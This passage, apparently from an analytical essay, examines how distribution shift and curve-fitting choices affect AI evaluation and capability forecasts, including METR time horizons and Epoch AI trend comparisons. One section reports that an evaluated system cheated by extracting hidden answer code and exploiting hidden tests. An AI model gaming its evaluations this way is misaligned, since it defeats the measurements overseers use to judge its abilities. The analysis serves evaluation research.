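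The kind of shift also affects which remedies work. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 classifiers with 20 methods on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records. The methods made classifiers more reliable on their worst groups under some kinds of shift but not others. Their effects differed between spurious correlations, where a feature such as a photograph's background predicts the answer in training but not afterwards, and groups missing from the training data. A method that worked in one safety evaluation may therefore fail in another with a different shift.

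### Correct and misspecified candidates

A change of inputs is less dangerous for a candidate that describes the relation correctly. A candidate is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true probability of every outcome for every x; otherwise it is misspecified. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that when the inputs change, maximum likelihood, the ordinary method of fitting, is still optimal in the limit of large samples if the model is correctly specified, but generally not if it is misspecified.

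Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short derivation. Let p* be the true probability and p the probability under any other setting of the parameters. For every x, the expected values satisfy

E[ log p*(y | x) ] − E[ log p(y | x) ] ≥ 0

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The true setting therefore has the best expected log score at every x, and so the best average score over any mix of values of x. This makes the same setting best for both the evidence conditions and the target, and maximum likelihood finds it with enough data.

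The argument fails for a misspecified candidate, because no single setting is best at every x. Fitting trades errors at some values of x against errors at others, and common values count for more. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) gives the example of a straight line fitted to a quadratic relation. If the truth is y = x² and the data are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, the best line by squared error is y = x − 1/6, which is never off by more than 1/6 in that range. At x = 2.5, that line predicts 2.3, but the true value is 6.25. The best line for data spread evenly between x = 2 and x = 3 is about y = 5x − 6.2, which predicts 6.3 at x = 2.5.

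If one candidate model is correctly specified and the evaluator has enough data, that model will have the best expected log score for every mix of inputs. If all the candidates are misspecified, as is nearly always the case in AI evaluation, each one's best fit depends on the mix, and their ranking can change with it.

Even with a correct candidate, "enough data" may be a great deal. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of problems, the extra error on the target shrinks roughly in proportion to

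Tr( I_T · I_S⁻¹ ) / n

where n is the number of data points. I_S is the Fisher information under the evidence conditions, which measures how precisely a typical data point determines the parameters, and I_T is the same quantity for the target. Without a shift, the trace Tr equals the number of parameters. For a line through the origin, whose only parameter is its slope, it is the average of x² in the target divided by the average of x² in the evidence. If the evidence has values of x around 1 and the target has values around 10, the ratio is 100, and the evaluator needs 100 times as many data points for the same accuracy on the target. A forecaster with 15 AI systems can't collect 1,500. The paper also proves that no other method can do better in general, so this is a limit on the evidence and not a weakness of maximum likelihood.

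Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) argue in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that changes of inputs still matter if one responds to Shimodaira's result by using a model flexible enough to be correct. Very flexible models overfit, so someone still has to choose how complex the model should be. People usually choose by cross-validation, and a change of inputs heavily biases the ordinary cross-validation score. Their argument seems right, and it applies more strongly to AI evaluation, where there are often too few data to fit a flexible curve at all.

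### How often the order changes in practice

The algebra shows that a shift can change which candidate is best, but doesn't always. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from machine learning, where the candidates are trained networks and researchers can test hundreds of them on both the original and the shifted data.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared the accuracy of many classifiers on ordinary test data with their accuracy on shifted data, such as newly collected photographs or satellite images from later years. Plotted on a suitable scale, the paired accuracies often fell close to a straight line. Accuracy usually dropped under the shift, but classifiers that did better on the ordinary data also tended to do better on the shifted data. This is close to rank preservation, and it would justify choosing by held-out error even when that error greatly understates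 the error on the shifted data.

From the start, the pattern was weak for some artificial distortions of images and for tissue slides from a hospital that had not supplied training data. Teney and colleagues later found real data sets on which the two accuracies were inversely related, and argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of how they selected their classifiers. In 2024, Sanyal and colleagues showed that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can also break or reverse the pattern.

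A strong correlation among hundreds of classifiers comes largely from the contrast between poor and good ones. Once an evaluator has discarded the poor ones, a small departure from the line can decide which of the few remaining candidates is best.

D'Amour and colleagues described this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy on pixelated images varied many times as much. For two such copies, H_B − H_A in the algebra above is close to zero, so almost any difference in the shift terms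 determines which one ranks higher.

Their introductory example is closer to forecasting AI capabilities. In a simple epidemic model, many combinations of transmission rate and infection duration fit the early growth in cases equally well but predict peaks of very different heights. More precise case counts from the first few weeks would barely help to choose among these combinations.

The 2026 study by Nagarsekar and colleagues is the clearest recent test of how a shift affects model selection. For each task, they trained 48 networks on the same data, with different sizes, learning rates and other settings. They ranked the networks once by loss on validation data and once by loss on deployment data, meaning the data on which a user would need predictions. They then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They repeated this process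 20 or 30 times for each task.

| Task | Deployment data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules (five versions) | Random molecules, or molecules with new core structures | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| Response of cancer cells to drugs | New drugs | 0.19 |
| Fitness of amylase variants | Variants with changes at other positions | 0.01 |
| Fitness of protein-core variants | Variants fitter than any in training | −0.10 |

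Two of the five molecular versions used random splits, with no deliberate shift, so not all of the upper range is evidence that the correlation survives a shift. But the correlation was still 0.72 in one version where the researchers tried to make validation fail. They drew the validation molecules from the same families as the training molecules and gave the deployment molecules new core structures.

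On the protein-core data, the researchers trained the networks on the less fit half of the variants and tested them on the fitter half. Choosing the network with the lowest validation loss was hardly better than choosing at random. Its median squared error at deployment was 22.9, compared with 23.0 for a random pick and 20.6 for the best network available. The best network was typically four times as wide as the chosen one and had about twice the learning rate, so the shift had changed what kind of network was best. An evaluator who has results only for weaker AI systems faces a similar problem when choosing a candidate model for stronger ones.

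The study also distinguishes shifts that make the data harder from shifts that reorder the networks. In a series of increasingly severe artificial shifts on one molecular task, the error of the chosen network rose from 0.35 to 0.83, but the rank correlation fell only from 0.52 to 0.40. Nagarsekar and colleagues then took the drug data and moved the examples that all the networks had found hard into the deployment set, expecting validation to fail. Instead, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one repetition and 0.71 in another. The networks found much the same examples hard, so the change raised their errors by similar amounts. The researchers point out that this test is circular, because they built it from the networks' own errors, but it still shows that a deployment set can be much harder without changing the order of the networks.

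The figures in the table exclude networks in which most of the units had stopped working. The researchers added this exclusion after seeing the amylase results. With those networks included, the amylase correlation was −0.75, because the nearly constant predictors described earlier did badly in validation and well at deployment. The study used small, simple networks and biological data, so its numbers don't apply to curves of AI capability, but it does show that the severity of a shift is a poor guide to whether the models' ranking will stay the same.

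*False Floors* provides evidence from AI safety. Bhatti and Vaddina study safety routers, which read each request and send it to one of several AI systems. Researchers usually compare a router with the best single system, and Bhatti and Vaddina examine what happens when that system is picked using the test data. The candidates here are AI systems rather than models of risk, but the choice has the same form, because in both cases someone picks the option with the lowest error on the available data and uses it on other data.

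The main data set contains the responses of 44 AI systems to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Bhatti and Vaddina divided the requests into five parts, chose the system with the lowest rate of harmful responses on four of them, and compared its rate on the fifth with that of the system that did best there. They call the difference the selection cost. When they divided the requests at random, the difference was 0.003 for a choice between two systems and 0.03 for a choice among all 44. When they kept whole categories together, so that the fifth part contained only kinds of request absent from the other four, it rose to 0.045 and 0.113.

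The selection cost is larger than the selection regret because the system that looks best in hindsight on a small set of requests is partly lucky. With 44 systems to choose from, luck could account for a good deal of the 0.113. It probably explains little of the 0.045 for pairs of systems, because the total cost for pairs under random division was only 0.003. Under random division, the system chosen from a pair did worse than the other on the remaining requests in 6% of cases, by an average of 0.04 in those cases. With new categories, it did worse in 21% of cases, by an average of 0.20.

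The effect was much smaller on most other data. Only three of the study's seven safety data sets met the researchers' preset test for a higher loss under new categories. On AIR-Bench, the largest, the researchers had predicted a loss of at least 0.02 for pairs of systems but found 0.005, compared with 0.0002 under random division. Three of the four data sets that failed the test included some systems with no harmful responses, which leaves little room for a mistake to cause a large loss.

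Even the main result depends heavily on how one measures harm. The loss from choosing among all 44 systems was 0.113 when a response counted as harmful if either of two automated judges flagged it, but only 0.012 under one of the judges alone. For pairs of systems, the increase under new categories appeared with either judge, so that finding is more reliable. However, much of the difference between the two ways of dividing the requests comes from one category, copyright. Without it, the difference for pairs falls from 0.041 to 0.011.

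Bhatti and Vaddina had also predicted that the loss would be higher on data sets where the ranking of systems varied more between categories, but they found no such relation. On HarmBench, a set of attacks designed to make AI systems misbehave, the system that was safest overall was the safest against only two of the 16 kinds of attack. Yet choosing between two systems by their results on other attacks led to a loss of only 0.002. A ranking that often changes does little harm if the candidates that swap places have similar errors, so an evaluator needs to know how large the differences are as well as the ranking.

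## Choosing the curve that turns test results into a capability estimate

METR's time horizon estimates depend on which curve it fits to the test results. In March 2026, METR compared alternative curves and found that several predicted held-out results about equally well. But their estimates of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest measured horizon, ranged from about 8 to 12 hours.

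### From passes and failures to a horizon

At that time METR's suite had about 230 tasks, in about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. Each AI system typically attempted every task eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail. METR then fitted a logistic curve to the system's results. If people need a time t for a task, the curve gives the system's chance of success as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

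The parameter h is the 50% horizon, because p(t) equals 1/2 when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the task length at which the chance of success is p gives

p-horizon = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth as long, which implies a slope of about 0.6. Both horizons are calculated from h and β, so anything that makes the curve shallower increases the ratio between them.

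For each system separately, METR chooses the h and β that give the observed results the best total log score. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 20 tasks counts about 4.5 times as much as a family of one.

### Curves that predicted about equally well

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. METR tried several ways to stop these failures from distorting the fit. The fixed-slope version uses the same slope, β, for all systems. The reliability ceiling multiplies every predicted probability by 0.995, so even a trivial task has at least a 1-in-200 chance of failure. The Cauchy curve has a similar S-shape but approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly, so it can predict a 6% chance of failure where the logistic curve predicts 0.7%. The Weibull curve comes from the study of survival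 times and treats failure as an event that happens partway through the task.

METR also tried non-parametric methods, which don't assume a particular formula. One averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. Another, local regression, fits a short line around each task length and gives nearby tasks more weight.

METR compared the curves by leave-one-family-out validation to avoid leakage between similar tasks. For each system and each family of tasks, it fitted the curve without that system's attempts at that family, then predicted the results it had left out. It scored the predictions by squared error and log score.

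The fixed-slope curve did best on both scores. Local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions performed about equally well. The fixed slope probably did best because one system's results are too noisy to determine its slope, so sharing a slope across systems removes more error than it adds. When Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a shared slope also beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 held-out measures.

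### Why held-out error left the estimate open

For Opus 4.6, the alternatives differed about 1.5-fold at 50% success and 2-fold at 80%. The published figure of 12 hours comes from a curve with its own slope. The fixed-slope curve, which had the lowest held-out error, gives about 8 hours 20 minutes. The horizons METR reports for the two curves imply these chances of success:

| Task length | Separate slope | Fixed slope |
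|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 51% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |

For tasks of up to eight hours, the curves differ by at most about five percentage points. But both are so shallow near 50% that a five-point difference changes the task length at which a curve crosses 50% by more than three hours. If the fixed-slope curve were exactly right, the other curve's expected squared error would be higher by only about 0.003 on an eight-hour task and 0.008 on a 16-hour task.

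Held-out error averages these small differences over the whole suite, which has few long tasks. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 had measured human times. A curve can therefore have the lowest average error because it predicts short tasks well, even though a strong system's horizon depends on the long tasks. There are too few long tasks to score the curves on them separately with any precision.

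Nguyen and Fithian's curves predict better but have the same limitation. They replace the logarithm of human time with a flexible function, shared by all systems, that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The function is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems, and it rises in a nearly straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR had earlier tried flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each system.

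Some of their tests used a loss that depends only on the horizon a curve gives. For the 80% horizon, each failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds 0.8 to the loss, and each success on a longer task adds 0.2. The expected loss is lowest when the horizon is the task length at which the system's true success rate is 80%. This loss is better for estimating the horizon than squared error over the whole curve.

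Nguyen and Fithian tested two versions of their approach, and both had lower average losses than the fixed-slope curve on all 12 measures. However, much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4 from 2023. A reviewer deciding whether to release a system in 2026 gains little from a better estimate for GPT-4, and cannot tell from the overall average how much better the new curves are for strong systems.

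Sharing a slope or a difficulty function also assumes that a new system's success falls with task length much as its predecessors' did. This assumption seems reasonable for a small improvement on an earlier system. It is harder to defend for a system trained in a new way, and past systems' results cannot show whether it holds.

### Easy tasks, public tasks and uncertain lengths

Failures on very easy tasks can change the estimate for hard ones. Under the log score, the penalty for failing a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success is 6.9, ten times the penalty for failing a task with even odds. Fitting the curve to reduce these penalties makes it shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

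METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A measure of capability shouldn't fall when the results strictly improve. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon changed substantially, and it was the closest to the upper end of the task suite.

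A mistake in METR's own procedure worked in the same direction. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting program used regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values, in the form of a penalty on the square of each curve's slope, β. This pulled every slope towards zero and made the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting the mistake lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The problem was the choice of zero, since METR's predictions of held-out results improved when it pulled the slopes towards their average instead, and kept improving as it pulled harder. At the limit, every system has the same slope, which is the fixed-slope curve.

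The choice of tasks can matter as much as the curve. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but the statements and solutions of about 15% are public, so a developer might have trained a system on them. Dropping the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5–10% for most systems, but cut it by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, for Opus 4.6.

Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks in which a system has to optimise something, such as a program's speed. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time at one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never succeeded at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at optimisation and that a few tasks have a large influence on the result. If so, both figures are legitimate estimates for slightly different mixes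 of work.

The task lengths are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third of a task's true length and three times that length. Where no person had completed a task, staff estimated its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high by chance, which tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest systems. Capping every task's length at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%.

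METR also tried a method called SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate". It added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the separate-slope estimate to 7 hours 38 minutes, but the fixed-slope estimate only to 7 hours 51 minutes. Much of the disagreement between the curves may therefore come from errors in the task lengths. But the correction is an extrapolation, and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

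Another correction goes the other way. METR averages only the successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that accounting for people who gave up or got the task wrong raises horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time would barely change, since the error would affect every system, but it would be a serious problem for a reviewer using a fixed threshold in hours. Comparing the curves' held-out error would not clearly reveal any of these errors, because the held-out tasks have the same faulty lengths.

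### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

An "80% horizon of one hour" can mean that the system has an 80% chance of success on an hour-long task of average difficulty, or on an hour-long task picked at random. The two meanings differ because tasks that take people the same time can vary greatly in how hard they are for an AI.

Suppose a system's chance of success on tasks of average difficulty follows the logistic curve with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1. It succeeds 80% of the time on an hour-long task of average difficulty. Suppose also that a third of hour-long tasks are as easy for it as an average 10-minute task, a third are average, and a third are as hard as an average six-hour task. Its chances of success on the three groups are 96%, 80% and 40%, so it succeeds only 72% of the time on a random hour-long task. If difficulty varies this much at every length, the 80% horizon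 for a random task is about 33 minutes.

In this example, both definitions give a 50% horizon of four hours, because the easier four-hour tasks raise the average by as much as the harder ones lower it. An evaluator who checks only the 50% horizon would miss the difference between the definitions.

METR's logistic curve is closer to the random-task meaning, because length is its only input and it is fitted to the easy and hard tasks of each length together. Nguyen and Fithian also define the horizon this way. One of their models estimates a separate difficulty for every task, so they have to average over those difficulties to get a horizon. Without that step, a similar model would give the horizon for tasks of average difficulty, which is too long for predicting success on a random task.

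The data support treating task difficulty separately from task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at the same task had the same outcome. If attempts were independent and length alone determined the chance of success, the figure would be about 60%. Repeating a task many times therefore adds much less evidence than testing the system on new tasks.

For a release decision, the random-task meaning usually seems more appropriate, since a reviewer rarely knows in advance how hard users' tasks will be for the system. Neither meaning is safe to rely on when an attacker can look for the easy cases.

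### Deciding what counts as success

Before fitting the curve, evaluators have to classify each attempt as a pass or a failure. In June 2026, this decision changed an estimate far more than the choice of curve had. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public system it had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests.

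| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, and it relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge what the system could do.

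Validation can't show which of these rules to use, because each one changes the outcomes that a curve has to predict. A curve with a low error under the standard rule predicts how often the system will finish a task honestly in METR's tests. That can be lower than how often it could finish honestly if it tried, because it may take shortcuts on tasks it could solve without them. If the danger is that a system will break out of its restrictions, a successful exploit is evidence of a relevant ability, even if it deserves no credit as software engineering.

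### Task selection and newer measures

METR responds to concerns about curve fitting by saying that task selection is a larger source of uncertainty and that most reasonable alternative fits stay within its confidence intervals. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refitting the curve. They often extend by a factor of two in each direction. For Opus 4.6, the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes the fixed-slope estimate of about 8 hours 20 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that there was too much noise to tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

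METR's reply is right about any single choice of curve, but when several reasonable choices are combined, their effects can add up. With only private tasks and the SIMEX correction, the estimate for Opus 4.6 falls to 5 hours 20 minutes with a separate slope, and to 5 hours 9 minutes, just below the published interval, with a reliability ceiling. Most of the alternatives METR tried move recent 50% horizons down, so the shifts look more like bias than noise that would average out. The intervals also can't account for kinds of work missing from the suite, because the resampling only uses tasks already in it.

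METR has been running out of long tasks, and a better curve cannot replace them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. One was a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

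METR also used the speedrun for a new measure, the expenditure horizon (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*). This is the budget at which an AI system and people achieve the same improvement. Below it the AI is cheaper, and above it people are. Six AI systems had estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure uses the size of an improvement instead of a pass or a failure, so it doesn't need a success curve. But it still needs a human baseline, which METR put at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. That figure comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI system's estimates, and METR considers it very uncertain.

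The updated suite that Kinniment and colleagues presented in November 2026 adds some of the missing long tasks. Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates, so errors in task length could matter more than before. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not keep rising with the logarithm of human time for tasks longer than those in the old suite. It could level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply. In either case, a curve chosen on the shorter tasks would give the wrong horizon for the longer ones.

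## Choosing the curve that projects capability forward

A success curve gives the horizon of one AI system. To forecast the horizons of later systems, METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting system's 50% horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, so a single number, the doubling time, describes the trend.

### Where the line starts

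People who agree that growth is exponential can still disagree about how much past data to fit. When METR replaced its 170-task suite with a 228-task one in January 2026, it reported doubling times for three starting dates. The last column below projects Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon on the new suite one year forward at each of the new rates.

| Systems included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Opus 4.5's horizon extended by a year |
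|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours |

Changing only the start date of the data changes the forecast almost fivefold. Including older systems provides more data, but the growth they show may be out of date. Starting later follows recent progress more closely but leaves only a handful of systems. METR gave no confidence interval for the shortest period.

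Changing the tasks also made the trend steeper, because the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new suite, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The old and new intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days).

Errors in the newest horizons can steepen the line too. METR (2026) very tentatively estimated that correcting for noise in the task lengths would cut the strongest systems' horizons by about 30%. That is about half a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the 89-day rate. An error of that size hardly matters for a forecast of when systems will reach a distant threshold, but in the last two or three points it may determine whether a trend looks straight or seems to bend upwards.

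A forecaster may also have reason to expect the growth rate to change. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Developers can raise that share quickly only while it is small. If that prediction is right, the line that starts in 2024 is the better guide for a few months, and the longer line is better after that.

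### Eight curves and an expanding window

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of capability instead of assuming a straight line. The measures are the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. In the formulas, y is the measure and t is the number of years since the first observation.

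| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One trend for reasoning systems, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break | At most one change of speed; BIC decides whether to include it |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c·ln t), c ≥ 0 | Very gradual acceleration |
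| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | Speed rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct), c > 0 | Speed rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Capability becomes infinite at t₀ |

Reasoning systems work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them to do this well. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. For METR's data, y is the logarithm of the horizon, so the global linear curve means the horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means its doubling time keeps shrinking.

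Epoch AI compared the curves by expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the systems released by an initial cutoff (January 2024 for METR's horizons), used it to predict the later ones, and recorded the errors. It then added the next system to the fitting data and repeated the process until the data ran out.

The size of the error depends on how far ahead the curve has to predict. Epoch AI calculated the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) for the next system only and for all systems released within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose in advance to use the six-month figure as its main criterion. Six months is long enough to be a real forecast and short enough to leave several windows to average over.

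One unusual system may determine which curve has the lowest error. To check this, Epoch AI dropped each observation in turn, or blocks of 10% for daily data, and compared the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of best-performing curves. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate and does not claim it is a formal statistical test. Its broad conclusions also held across four ways of preparing the data, such as including only record-setting systems or only the main numbered releases of three large developers.

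The reasoning split did best on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning systems started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that the acceleration may not show up on WeirdML because the benchmark allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so a break would be hard to detect.

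The finding that progress sped up is fairly strong, because it doesn't depend on which accelerating curve is right. The evidence on the future rate is much weaker. On each of the three measures, several faster-than-linear curves did nearly as well as the best curve, and Epoch AI says it cannot pin down a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters more for longer forecasts, since two curves that perform equally well six months ahead can give very different projections for three years ahead.

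The winning candidate also benefited from hindsight. A forecaster in January 2024 could not have proposed separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning systems, because no reasoning system had been released. Epoch AI scored the split on later data, but it got the idea for the split from those same data. The candidate's low error therefore probably overstates how well a forecaster could have done at the time.

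There are also fewer independent tests than windows. A system released in August 2025 counts towards the six-month error of every window that ends in the six months before its release. If that system is unusually strong, it raises the errors of slow-growing curves in several windows.

None of the eight curves levels off. The limits on c and p prevent the smooth curves from slowing, so only the two candidates made of separate lines could have shown a slower recent trend. The comparison therefore strongly supports some kind of acceleration over constant progress, but it does not test for a plateau.

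### Four shapes with almost the same score

A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data considered four shapes for how ability changes over time, which were a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. It used results up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and modelled every test result directly. In this model, a system's chance of passing a task depends on the system's ability and the task's difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, with a random adjustment for each task.

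The four versions differed by at most about 6 ELPD points, and all had an average squared error of 0.067 in their predicted probabilities. When the analyst added METR's older results, the largest difference fell to about 3 points. But in the forecasts, the saturating version almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three all reached it eventually.

Even the versions without a plateau gave different dates. Some forecasters associate fully automated programming with a horizon of 125 years of human work at 80% reliability. An equal mix of the quadratic and the power law gave an average date of about April 2031 for reaching that horizon, and the straight line gave a date about 1.7 years later. The analyst concluded that the choice of shape depends mostly on what one believed before looking at the data.

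The near-tie is less surprising given that leave-one-out validation normally removes a single test result at a time. The model lets each system's ability lie above or below the growth curve. If one of Opus 4.5's results is missing, its other results determine its estimated ability almost completely, so the growth curve has very little effect on the prediction. All four shapes will therefore do about equally well, even if one of them is badly wrong about next year. To test the growth curve, an evaluator has to leave out whole systems, starting with the latest, as Epoch AI did.

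### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took 15 record-setting systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

h(d) = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

Here h is the 50% horizon, d is the release date, and γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. The horizon in minutes grows fastest at the inflection point, where it reaches half the ceiling. METR had reported that a sigmoid would put this point far in the future, but Ge and his co-authors found that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

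A second model gives a reason why progress might flatten. It separates the capability of the base system, B, from the contribution of reasoning, R:

h(d) = γ₁ · B(d) · (1 + γ₂ · R(d))

R applies only to systems trained to reason. B and R each follow a sigmoid, with inflection points on 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026 respectively. In this model, base systems improved quickly until further scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the overall trend going. When reasoning also matures, progress will stop unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

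The paper supports this with a theorem about k technologies whose effects multiply. Each follows a sigmoid, and their inflection points are a time α apart. Before the first technology begins to flatten, capability grows as e^(kx), where x is time. Between the first and last inflection points it is roughly

exp( −(α/2) · (k − x/α)² )

The growth rate, k − x/α, is the derivative of the exponent and falls steadily to zero. The theorem shows how a long period of near-exponential growth can end in a plateau without any single technology behaving unusually. But growth in this simplified version slows throughout, whereas METR's doubling times have shortened. The version Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can produce a speed-up, because reasoning arrives late and may improve faster than the base.

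They compared five fits by mean squared error in minutes. The right-hand column gives the square root, which is easier to interpret.

| Candidate | Mean squared error | Root, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two components, sigmoid | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two components, flexible spline | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two components, exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 |

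The table's comparison, which seems to favour the sigmoid strongly, is unfair, as the paper acknowledges. All the errors were calculated on the data used for fitting, and METR's exponential has fewer parameters than its rivals. The five fits also used different objectives. The single sigmoid minimised squared error in minutes, the same measure the table uses. METR minimised squared error in logarithms, and the two-component models maximised the probability of the observed passes and failures.

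Measuring error in minutes gives the newest systems nearly all the weight. On METR's old suite, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. A 10% error adds about 0.3 to the sum of squared errors for GPT-4 and about 300 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A curve can therefore be far off for the first few years and still score very well.

An approximate reconstruction shows how wrong the sigmoid can be. o3 and Grok 4, released shortly before and after its inflection date, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. The inflection point lies at half the ceiling, so the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes. If the curve also passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds. That is too short by a factor of about 50, but this error adds less than 2 to the mean squared error.

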